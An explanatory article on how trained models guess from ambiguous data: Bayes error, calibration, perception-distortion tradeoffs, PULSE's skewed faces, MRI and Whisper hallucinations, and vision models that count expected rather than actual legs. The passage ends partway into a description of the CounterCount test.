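# How statistically trained models guess from ambiguous data, and why they make characteristic errors

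## What it means to guess from incomplete data

An inference model infers an answer from its input using regularities learned from examples. Programs that read handwritten postcodes, speech transcribers and chatbots are all inference models. The term is broader than "reasoning model", which usually means a language model that writes out long working before it answers. It is also unrelated to engineers' use of "inference" for any run of a finished model. Engineers trained the postcode reader by running many labelled digits through it and adjusting it until its answers mostly matched the labels, without giving it a rule for what a 7 looks like. They then used it to read digits that were not among the examples.

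The training distribution is the population of cases that the training examples came from. New inputs from the same population are often compatible with more than one answer. Unless someone has built in a way to decline, the model guesses, giving roughly the response that past cases make most probable.

### Three situations that share one name

People call an input ambiguous in at least three situations, and the remedy differs each time.

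Sometimes several answers are acceptable. If a user asks for the French for "you", both *tu* and *vous* are correct. Asking the user whom they are addressing would help to choose between them, whereas more French in the training data would not.

Sometimes the data no longer contains the evidence needed to find the right answer. If a clerk wrote a 7 and the ink smeared, the scan may not show the stroke that distinguished it from a 1. Nobody can then recover the digit from the pixels, though the clerk may remember it. Shrinking a photograph can also remove evidence. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) compares two sets of labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. The original labels behave as if people had assigned them before the pictures were shrunk. A later set, CIFAR-10H, comes from people who saw the shrunken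 versions, and those labels are less certain.

A model may also have to guess because it never learned the fact. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The question is clear, but a reader who doesn't know Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss. That reader can look it up in a dictionary (it means head).

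Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it, as with "kichwa". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the cases themselves and remains however many examples the model gets, as with the coin. The digit reader's uncertainty about the smudge is aleatoric. A million more labelled smudges would give a better estimate of how often such a smudge is a 7, but wouldn't show whether this one is. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish this case from the choice between *tu* and *vous*, because in both the same input appears in training with different answers, and ordinary labels have no way to record that either answer is acceptable.

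But the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement of each case and separate completely when it has a second. The second measurement removes uncertainty that more examples of the first could not. However, a model with more measurements is harder to fit and needs more examples, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the difficulty of drawing the boundary to the word "reducible", whose meaning depends on what one counts as knowledge. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the model's internal parameters after training. A claim that an error is irreducible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies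 the input, since an error that is irreducible from one scan may be reducible from a better one.

The same probability can reflect different kinds of doubt. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally probable. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. The kind of doubt matters when the guesser can refuse to answer, wait, or look something up. Bayesians often argue that it doesn't matter if the guesser has to answer regardless, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that it may not.

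### The smudged digit

Take a pile of forms with one digit on each. In this pile 70% of the digits are 1s and 30% are 7s. Those are the priors, the probabilities of each answer before anyone looks at a particular form. Half of the 1s and six in ten of the 7s have smeared into the same blot. Those are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the blot given each answer. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of an answer once the blot is in view:

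$$P(1\mid \text{blot})=\frac{P(1)\,P(\text{blot}\mid 1)}{P(1)\,P(\text{blot}\mid 1)+P(7)\,P(\text{blot}\mid 7)}=\frac{0.7\times 0.5}{0.7\times 0.5+0.3\times 0.6}=\frac{0.35}{0.53}\approx 0.66$$

The best guess is "1", because the blot favours 7 by only six to five, while the prior favours 1 by seven to three. The best guess would be "7" only if a 7 were more than 2.3 times as likely as a 1 to produce the blot.

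Of 1,000 forms, 700 have a 1 and 300 have a 7, which gives 350 smudged 1s and 180 smudged 7s. All 530 have the same blot, so the model outputs "1" every time. It is right about the 350 smudged 1s, or 66% of the total, and wrong about all 180 smudged 7s.

Anyone who picks the rule with the highest average accuracy will pick the one that always answers "1", though this looks unfair to the 7s. If the model instead answered "1" at random 66% of the time and "7" the other 34%, it would get about 61 of the smudged 7s right but about 119 of the smudged 1s wrong, and its accuracy on the blots would fall from 66% to 55%.

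So the rule that maximises average accuracy concentrates its errors on the less common cases, but only where the evidence is weak. This pile has fewer clean 7s (120) than smudged ones (180), yet the model reads the clean ones correctly. The model also gives the same wrong answer every time it is shown the same blot, so a second attempt wouldn't help. Calling this rule "best" assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which is a choice about the loss, the number that training minimises. If misreading a 7 did more than about twice the harm of misreading a 1, the best answer to every blot would be "7", and all the errors would be on 1s instead.

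### The best possible error rate, and honest confidence

Even the best possible guesser gets 34% of these blots wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any guesser can achieve with the same input. If the clean digits are all legible, the Bayes error for the whole pile is 180 forms in 1,000, or 18%.

The floor can be calculated without a classifier. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains that, with two possible answers, the floor is the smaller of their two probabilities, averaged over all inputs. Here the smaller probability is 0.34 for 530 forms and zero for the other 470, so the average is again 0.18. In practice, the probabilities are hard to get. Labels from people who saw a worse version of the picture make the floor look too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* includes an estimate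 that lies above the test error of an existing image classifier, which is impossible for a true floor.

Trained models usually do worse than the ideal guesser, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate two reasons. The best rule that a given type of model can express may be worse than the ideal guesser's, and the rule the model learns from limited data may be worse than that best rule. They argue that the first gap nearly vanishes for large neural networks, which can express almost any rule. The second gap remains, especially where examples are sparse.

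Calibration is different from accuracy. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% are correct. A digit reader that answers "1, 66%" to every blot is calibrated, because 350 of the 530 blots, or 66%, are 1s. One that answers "1, 99%" makes the same mistakes but is badly calibrated. The calibrated reader still misreads every smudged 7, but someone could see its lower confidence and act on it, for instance by pulling the form for a human check.

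A model can also be calibrated without being as accurate as possible. A program that ignores the form and answers "1, 70%" each time is calibrated on this pile too, but it is right only 70% of the time, when 82% was possible. Nor does one confident error show that a model is miscalibrated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that wrongly answered "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty, but a calibrated model should be wrong on about 17 of every 100 such answers. Judging calibration therefore takes many answers, whether the model reads images or writes text. Calibration also holds only for a particular population. If the digit reader is moved to an office where 60% of the digits are 7s, with the same ink and the same smearing, the blot is a 1 only 36% of the time, but the reader will still report 66%.

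### Seeing as guessing

The idea is older than computing. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing rests on unconscious inference, in which the viewer draws conclusions from past experience so fast that they notice only the result. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, he called sensations "signs, not images" of their causes. A sign need not resemble its cause, as long as it appears reliably whenever the cause does, so that people can learn the regularities from experience. His example is a berry that forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, so its red color and sweet taste occur together.

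The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), describes the inference as a syllogism with a probabilistic premise. Shade on the upper part of a dot nearly always goes with a hollow, and this dot is shaded there, so the viewer sees a hollow. Turning the page upside down makes the same dot appear to bulge.

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) modelled this mathematically for moving shapes in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*. A moving edge seen through a small hole is ambiguous because it shows only its speed at right angles to itself, and any amount of sliding along its length would look the same. The visual system has to combine many such partial measurements, and it sometimes does so incorrectly. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when it contrasts strongly with its background,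 but diagonally when the contrast is low. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at either contrast.

Earlier accounts needed one rule for the correct cases and another for the illusion. Weiss and colleagues used one guesser with two assumptions: measurements of the image are noisy, and slow motion is more common than fast. The second assumption is the prior, a bell curve over velocities with its peak at zero. The likelihood comes from the image, and it gets broader as contrast falls, because a faint edge pins down its motion less well. For stripes moving in one direction, their formula comes down to

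$$v_{\text{seen}} = v_{\text{true}}\times\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2/\sigma_p^2}$$

where $S$ measures the strength of the brightness changes across the image, $\sigma$ is the assumed noise and $\sigma_p$ the spread of the prior. Suppose $S$ is four times the noise term. The estimate is then 80% of the true speed. Halving the contrast cuts $S$ to a quarter, and the estimate drops to 50%. Faint stripes should look slower, which is what most experiments on people have found, as *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* notes.

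The same reasoning explains the rhombus. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so their measurements are almost the same and leave a long band of possible velocities. At low contrast that band is wide and faint, and the prior pulls the estimate towards the band's slow end, which lies on the diagonal. The sides of a fat rhombus differ enough in angle to narrow down the velocity, so the prior has little effect. Three viewers judged rhombuses that ranged gradually from thin to fat, and the direction they reported shifted as the model predicted. The researchers fitted one free parameter by hand, the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\sigma_p$, but no value of it would have made thin rhombuses easier to judge than fat ones. The model also reproduced an older experiment with tilted lines, in which people at low contrast did far worse than chance when judging whether the lines moved up or down. Someone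 guessing without information would be right half the time, so scoring well below that requires a consistent wrong inference.

Adding the prior makes the model more accurate on average for natural scenes, according to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review of this literature. The faint thin rhombus is like the smudged 7 in that the evidence is weak and the true answer is unlikely under the prior.

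It is less clear how far this explains human vision. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow-motion prior, and their simple model did not exactly match how perceived speed depends on contrast. The same prior should also produce a related illusion, in which an object seems slower when the eyes follow it, if following it makes measurements less precise. *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect* reports a test of 50 people that found no large difference.

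The most direct challenge to the slow-motion prior comes from *But Still It Moves* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2020). Rideaux and Welchman trained a small neural network to classify the velocity of moving patches of photographs. Every speed was equally common in training, so the network had no basis for learning a slow-motion prior. It still judged faint stripes as slow and misjudged the motion of the thin rhombus just as people do. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so a slow patch varies less from frame to frame than a fast one, and the network had learned to treat low contrast as a sign of low speed. When they reversed that link in the training images, a new network judged faint patterns as *faster*. They then tested eight people with stripes whose speed jittered. The jitter made judgements less certain than low contrast did, so a slow-motion prior should have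 made the stripes look even slower, but they found no reliable slowing.

Eight people is a small sample, and a missing effect is weak evidence on its own, though the difference between jitter and low contrast was clear. The network results are harder to dismiss, because the researchers controlled everything that went into the networks. Rideaux and Welchman still accept a Bayesian description of vision as a guess from experience, but they say that earlier models had the wrong source for the prior knowledge. A guesser's mistakes can therefore closely match a theory's predictions even when the regularity behind them is one the theory doesn't include.

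## How the training objective determines the guess

As with the smudged digit, the best guess depends on how much each mistake costs. Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, so an ideal model responds to an input $x$ with whatever output $a$ has the lowest expected loss, given everything that $x$ leaves open:

$$\hat a(x)=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,a)\mid x\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true value, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the posterior probabilities.

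### One uncertain value under four losses

Suppose that, given the input, the true value is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The value could be the brightness of a pixel that lies just inside or just outside a dark shape.

Under squared error, $L=(Y-a)^2$, the expected loss of an output $a$ is

$$0.6\,a^2+0.4\,(10-a)^2=(a-4)^2+24$$

The expected loss is lowest at $a=4$, where it is 24. In general, the best output under squared error is the mean, $\hat a=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$. The value 4 never occurs, so a model can learn the probabilities perfectly and still give an answer that is certain to be wrong.

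Absolute error, $L=|Y-a|$, leads to 0 instead. Raising the output from 0 to 1 adds one unit of error in 60% of cases and removes one in 40%, so it doesn't pay. The best output is the median, a value with no more than half of the probability on either side of it:

$$P(Y<\hat a\mid x)\le\tfrac12\quad\text{and}\quad P(Y>\hat a\mid x)\le\tfrac12$$

Right-or-wrong scoring assigns a loss of 1 to any wrong answer, however close, and 0 to the right one. The guess that minimizes the expected loss is the most probable answer, $\hat a=\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$, which is also 0 here and is right 60% of the time. The median and the most probable answer coincide in this example because there are only two possible values. If the value were 0 with probability 0.4, 6 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.3, the mean would be 4.8, the median 6 and the most probable answer 0.

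Cross-entropy applies to models that output a probability $q(y\mid x)$ for every possible answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so its expected value is

$$-\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the true answer is 0 in 60% of cases and 10 in the other 40%. A model that assigns those probabilities has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. An even split raises the loss slightly, to 0.69. Giving 99% to 0 raises it to 1.85, because the model then gives only 1% to an answer that is true in four cases out of ten. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, prove the general result for a model that reconstructs images and may get the subject's group wrong. Expected cross-entropy is the sum of a part that depends only on the data and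 a penalty for any mismatch between the model's distribution $q$ and the posterior $P$, which is zero only when the two are equal. The best output under cross-entropy is therefore the whole posterior distribution. Language models are trained with this loss to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

### Picking and sampling

A user usually wants one answer rather than a list of probabilities. The software can pick the most probable answer, or it can sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities. In the example, a random draw is right 52% of the time, because the draw and the truth are both 0 in 36% of cases and both 10 in 16%. The other 48% of draws miss by 10, so the expected squared error is 48.

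| Rule | Output | Exactly right | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | never | 24 | 4.8 |
| Most probable value | 0 | 60% | 40 | 4 |
| Random draw | 0 or 10 | 52% | 48 | 4.8 |

The random draw isn't best on any of these scores. But over many cases its outputs are 60% zeros and 40% tens, like the true values, whereas one of the other two rules produces only fours and the other only zeros. Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the average squared error of a draw from the posterior is always exactly twice the lowest possible, because the truth and the draw vary independently around the same mean and their variances add.

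Many language models have a "temperature" setting, $T$, that allows behavior between sampling and always picking the most probable option. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T=0.5$ the 60/40 split becomes 69/31, and as $T$ approaches zero, the chance of choosing the most probable option approaches 100%.

Picking the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable sentence. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to opening a sentence with "The" and 40% to "A", and that "The" has four equally probable continuations while "A" has only one. Picking "The" leads to a sentence with a probability of 15%, while the sentence starting with "A" has a probability of 40%. Some systems therefore use beam search, which builds several sentences at once and compares them as they grow.

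### Why restored images come out blurred or partly invented

Many different sharp photographs would shrink to the same small, blurry one. Super-resolution programs output a single large image, and for years engineers trained most of them to minimize the squared difference between the output's pixels and the original's. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian et al., 2020) shows that the ideal output is then the average of all the realistic images that would shrink to the given input, weighted by their probability. If a strand of hair could lie in any of several places, the average has a faint smear across all of them. A better network would still produce this blur, because the blurred image minimizes the expected squared difference.

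Picking the single most probable image avoids averaging, but the result may look no more natural, because the most probable image can be quite untypical. Blau and Michaeli built pictures out of 100 small tiles, drawing each tile at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, and then added noise. The reconstructions that minimized squared error were blurry. The most probable reconstructions contained more and more blank tiles as the noise increased, although only one in eleven of the source tiles was blank. All blanks are identical while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so the prior probability of a blank is 5,400 times that of any particular digit image.

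A sharp, natural-looking output has to contain one specific set of details out of the many that fit. All the candidates shrink to the same input, so the input isn't enough to pick one. The details come from regularities in the training images, and some of them will be wrong for the photograph in question.

Blau and Michaeli turned this conflict into a theorem about two quantities. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and the original, by whatever measure one likes. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs, taken together, match the distribution of real images. It has a concrete meaning: if a perfect judge has to tell outputs from real images, the judge succeeds half the time when the distributions match and more often as they diverge. With $p_X$ for the distribution of real images, $p_{\hat X}$ for that of the outputs, $d$ for the distance between them and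 $\Delta$ for the measure of distortion, the best match available within a distortion limit $D$ is

$$P(D)=\min\ d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" proves that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ rises, and that the curve is convex for most of the usual distances $d$. It can't rise because a looser limit on distortion allows everything that a tighter one does. Convexity means that, close to the most accurate end of the curve, a small further gain in accuracy brings a large loss of realism. Two companion theorems show that when the input doesn't determine the original, no measure of distortion guarantees that minimising it will reproduce the natural distribution. Minimising distortion may happen to do so in one particular setting, but where the minimiser is unique, an arbitrarily small change to the setting can break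 the match.

For squared error the curve has an exact formula, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) credits to Freirich and colleagues (2021):

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the lowest possible squared error. $P$ is the root-mean-square distance the outputs would have to move for their distribution to match that of the real values, and $P^*$ is that distance when the output is always the mean. In the example with 0 and 10, $D^*$ is 24 and $P^*$ is $\sqrt{24}$, so a perfect match raises the squared error to $24+24=48$, the same as that of the random draw. Halving the distance raises it only to $24+6=30$. A model can do that by going halfway from the mean to the draw, which gives an output of 2 or 7, although these values, like the mean, never occur.

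Blau and Michaeli also plotted distortion against realism for 16 super-resolution programs, using pictures enlarged fourfold. No program was near the best on both measures. The most realistic programs had a root-mean-square error almost $\sqrt2$ times that of the most accurate, close to the factor expected from drawing a picture at random from the posterior.

Perceptual quality in this sense measures how realistic outputs are, not whether they match the original. A program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would score perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover inputs that uniquely determine the original, where accuracy and realism need not conflict.

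### PULSE and the source of its skewed faces

In 2020, Menon and colleagues at Duke University published PULSE, a program that enlarges pictures of faces. It uses StyleGAN, a separate model that turns lists of random numbers into realistic faces. PULSE starts from a random list, generates a face, shrinks it, compares the result with the small input, and adjusts the list to reduce the difference. After 100 such steps, it has usually found a sharp face that almost exactly matches the input when shrunk. It can turn an input of 16 by 16 pixels into an image of 1,024 by 1,024, which has 4,096 pixels for each one in the input.

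Forty people rated PULSE's results at a lower magnification on a scale from 1 to 5. Its faces averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and below 3 for the two competing neural networks. On an automatic measure of naturalness, PULSE's largest images scored better than the real photographs. Neither test measured whether the face belonged to the right person.

In June 2020 someone gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t) ...* (2020) reported similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and described the argument that followed. PULSE's creators thought the skew probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased."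 The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search, because he had obtained more varied faces from the same model and picture by starting from different random points. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, objected to the idea that bias comes only from data. LeCun replied that he had meant only this case, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient.

Menon and colleagues then tested several explanations. Searching a different part of StyleGAN's inputs made no apparent difference, and neither did using more random starting points, which is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's result. The search found a matching face for 79% of Black people's photographs, 83% of white people's and 90% of Latino people's, but they considered these differences too small to be the main cause. They settled on StyleGAN itself as the main cause, citing an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which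 72.6% of its generated faces were white. However, Fabian Offert pointed out in Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* that StyleGAN's training photographs were more diverse than PULSE's results would suggest.

The best evidence on the dispute comes from cats and dogs. Jalal and colleagues trained three versions of a later StyleGAN, on 20%, 50% and 80% cats, so that they could change the data while keeping the method fixed. They also compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which draws a random image from those compatible with the input, according to their probability. For the two unbalanced versions, they used test pictures in the same proportions as the training data. A separate classifier counted how many animals came out as the wrong species. These are the counts for inputs of 8 by 8 pixels:

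| Training data | Test pictures | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Sampling: cats wrong | Sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 80% cats | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 | 123 | 71 | 94 |
| 50% cats | 500 cats, 500 dogs | 160 | 179 | 119 | 146 |

Changing the data reversed the direction of PULSE's errors, and balancing the data nearly removed the skew, although some of it returned when the input was a single pixel. This supports LeCun's view. But with the data held at 20% cats, changing the method reduced the share of cats reconstructed as dogs from 81% to 56%, so PULSE had exaggerated an imbalance already in the data.

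Jalal and colleagues explain the exaggeration with the same arithmetic as for the smudged digit. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a cat is never more than twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurry picture. The posterior probability of a dog is then at least two thirds for every picture, so a program that maximises accuracy will never output a cat. PULSE doesn't calculate the most probable species, but its errors followed this pattern closely.

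With 20% cats, posterior sampling made more errors in total than PULSE (129 against 111), much as the random draw in the numerical example was right less often than the fixed answer (52% of the time against 60%). It made similar numbers of errors on each species, but because there were fewer cats, it got 56% of the cats wrong and only 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group makes up more than half of the population and the input can't always distinguish it from the others, no method can both output the groups in their true proportions and have the same error rate for each.

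Their tests on human faces are less conclusive because they used different generators for PULSE and for sampling. The better likenesses from sampling could have come from either the method or the generator.

### Invented and erased structure in medical scans

A wrongly restored medical scan can mislead a doctor. A complete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan would take several hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), so hospitals collect only part of the data in a few minutes and use software to reconstruct the image. The paper reproduces two failures from earlier studies. In one, the software added a groove to the brain's surface in the image. In the other, it removed the signs of a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee.

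*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes reconstruction as a balance between the measured data and the prior, and notes that such errors become more likely as scanners collect less data. Older methods with hand-written priors also make errors, but often by smoothing out fine structures. Readers can see that a smooth patch lacks detail, but may mistake an invented groove for real anatomy.

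Erasure follows from the losses described above. Suppose a bright spot appears in 2% of the scans that fit the measurements. The best output under squared error shows the spot at 2% of its brightness, too faint to notice, and the best output under right-or-wrong scoring shows no spot. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tests erasure directly. Researchers copied a detail from one person's brain scan into another's, calculated the measurements a scanner would have made of the combined image, and gave these to a reconstruction network. The output resembled the brain without the detail, so the network had in effect removed the detail as noise.

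Finding such errors across many scans takes a different kind of test, because a small false structure hardly changes an average over the whole image. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed one at the US Food and Drug Administration, described in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They use a complete scan as the reference and discard part of its data, either by shrinking a computed tomography (CT) image by a factor of four or by keeping a third of an MRI scan's measurements. A network then restores the image. Their program slides a small window over the restored image and the reference and compares the two at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. Every pair of patches disagrees on the finest detail, where noise dominates, so the program flags a patch only if the agreement breaks down at a coarser level than a preset limit.

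In one CT example, the network turned a single loop of bowel into two and added a structure that looked like plaque. Both errors looked plausible until someone compared them with the reference. Kc and colleagues set the limit for flagging a patch from errors that experts had marked or from the physics of the scanner. A stricter limit flags more patches, including more false alarms, so a hallucination rate from this test is hard to interpret unless the limit is reported too. The test also needs the complete scan, so it can't be used on a patient who has had only the quick one. The individual cases show that networks invent and erase anatomy, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

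### Transcripts of silence

Speech recognition allows a cleaner measurement, because a recording without speech should produce an empty transcript, so any word in the output is invented. Most of the research concerns Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio and released in 2022.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts it examined contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. According to the summary in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, which led later researchers to study silence.

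Whisper produces a transcript token by token, and each prediction depends on both the audio and the text so far. When there is no speech, the audio does little to favor one sentence over another, so the predictions depend mostly on what transcripts usually contain. The text Whisper invents fits this explanation. Barański and colleagues gave Whisper large-v3 recordings without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) lists what they found: repeated acknowledgements, phrases typical of subtitles, fillers, markers for applause and imitations of animal sounds.

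*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) also tested whether noise around real speech has the same effect. The researchers took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides, with and without overlap, to make 416,000 test files. They chose these combinations because they had found that such additions caused many hallucinations.

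Later tests produced higher rates for the same version of Whisper. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% on recordings without speech and 72.6% for a much smaller version of the model, so the larger size did not lower the rate. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports 61.9% for silence and 99.9% for real recordings without voices. Rates for this one model therefore range from 40% to nearly 100%, depending heavily on the choice of recordings and perhaps on the software around the model.

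Other recognisers make the same mistake. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested four of them on a set of noise recordings, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. The researchers also tested their own system, which was trained to register how uncertain the audio was. It produced text for 4.5% of the files, but they had assembled the test set themselves.

Engineers can block many inventions with a separate program that detects speech and skips the rest. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that the cause remains in the model's learned parameters, so the inventions return when someone runs the model without the filter. Aparin and colleagues instead found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies inventions and shifted the activity away from it. This cut large-v3's rate of invention from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy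 on speech.

Further training on recordings without speech is another common remedy, but it can make a model omit real speech. One retrained version of Whisper in the same 2026 comparison wrote text on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also deleted 58% of repeated speech and recovered fewer real phrases than any other version. Training that penalises false words more than missing ones will produce a model that leaves words out. The best version wrote text on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8% for the original. Its word error rate on a standard test of read English rose by half a percentage point, and it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

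## When expectation overrides what is in the input

The smudged 7 had lost the stroke that identified it, so even the best possible guesser would have answered "1". But models also give the usual answer when the input clearly shows a different one. Vision language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, often answer "four" when asked to count the legs of a dog pictured with five. People count five in the same picture, so the evidence is in the input and this error isn't part of the Bayes error.

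### How much evidence a strong expectation requires

For two competing answers, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(5\mid \text{picture})}{P(4\mid \text{picture})}=\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}\times\frac{P(\text{picture}\mid 5)}{P(\text{picture}\mid 4)}$$

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 dogs in photographs have four legs and the other one has five. The prior odds are then 999 to 1 in favour of "four". The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the picture is if the dog has five legs than if it has four. It has to exceed 999 before "five" becomes the better guess, and reach 8,991 before "five" has a 90% probability of being right.

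These numbers are easier to reach than they look, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Ten clues that each favour five legs by two to one give a ratio of 1,024, which is enough. Suppose a careful viewer counts five legs on 95% of five-legged dogs and, by mistake, on one in 10,000 four-legged dogs. A count of five then has a likelihood ratio of 9,500, and the probability of five legs is 90%. If a careless viewer makes that mistake on one in 100 four-legged dogs, the ratio is only 95 and the probability is 9%, so this viewer is right to dismiss the count as a slip and answer "four".

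A model can also give good evidence too little weight. A simple way to describe this is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power below 1. At a power of one half, the careful viewer's ratio of 9,500 counts as only 97, and the probability of "five" drops from 90% to 9%. The original ratio would have to be almost a million to overturn the prior. An ideal guesser with the same evidence would have answered "five", so these errors add to the unavoidable ones. However, an outside observer can't tell whether a model underweighted a good count or correctly gave little weight to a bad one.

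Training does little to discourage either habit. A model that ignored the legs and always gave "four" a probability of 99.9% would have an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.008 on these photographs, so learning to count could reduce the loss by at most that much.

### Animals with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then drew each animal from the side and edited the drawing to add one leg. The researchers threw out the poor results, leaving 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds, and saved each picture at three sizes, for a total of 273 images. They made another 1,119 images for six other tasks, such as counting the stripes on an Adidas logo with an extra stripe.

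The wording of the questions was neutral, for instance "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models took the test: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on a set of 66 unaltered pictures. These are their average results on the main test, where "usual answer" means the one that the unaltered subject or the surrounding pattern would suggest:

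| Task | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one extra | 2% | 94% |
| Parts of altered car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Stars or stripes on altered flags | 9% | 89% |
| Pieces on altered chess and xiangqi boards | 26% | 68% |
| Rows and columns of altered game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 51% | 49% |
| Contents of the odd cell in a patterned grid | 22% | 43% |
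| Average of the seven tasks | 17% | 76% |

Exact accuracy on leg counts was 2.12%, and 94.14% of all answers gave the usual number. The usual number therefore made up about 96% of the wrong answers.

The questions about the illusions were yes-or-no, so the average of 51% is no better than guessing. The models answered correctly on 78% of the original illusions but only 24% of the altered ones, in which, for example, the two circles that look different in a famous illusion really are different sizes. Vo and colleagues invented the grid patterns, so the models couldn't have memorised them. In 43% of cases the models still gave the number that would have fitted the neighbouring cells, so an expectation can also come from the rest of the picture.

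Asking the models again rarely helped. Across five runs of the whole test, Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini repeated their most frequent answer 93% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 91%, but their accuracy was about 18%. That confidence was very poorly calibrated for altered pictures, though it could be reasonable for ordinary photographs.

The researchers also showed the animals to 78 people for 0.2 to 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs correctly on half of the altered animals and gave the usual number for 34%. At 2 seconds, they counted correctly on 94% and gave the usual number for 5%. People relied on expectation when a glimpse gave them little evidence and on the picture when they had time to look, as a good guesser should.

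### A wider test with small numbers

Low scores alone don't show that expectation is overriding the image, because guessing the usual number is reasonable when a model counts badly. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) therefore uses mostly small numbers, which models count most accurately. For each pair, an image generator produced an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one feature, leaving the rest alone. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. The final set, checked by hand, has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects.

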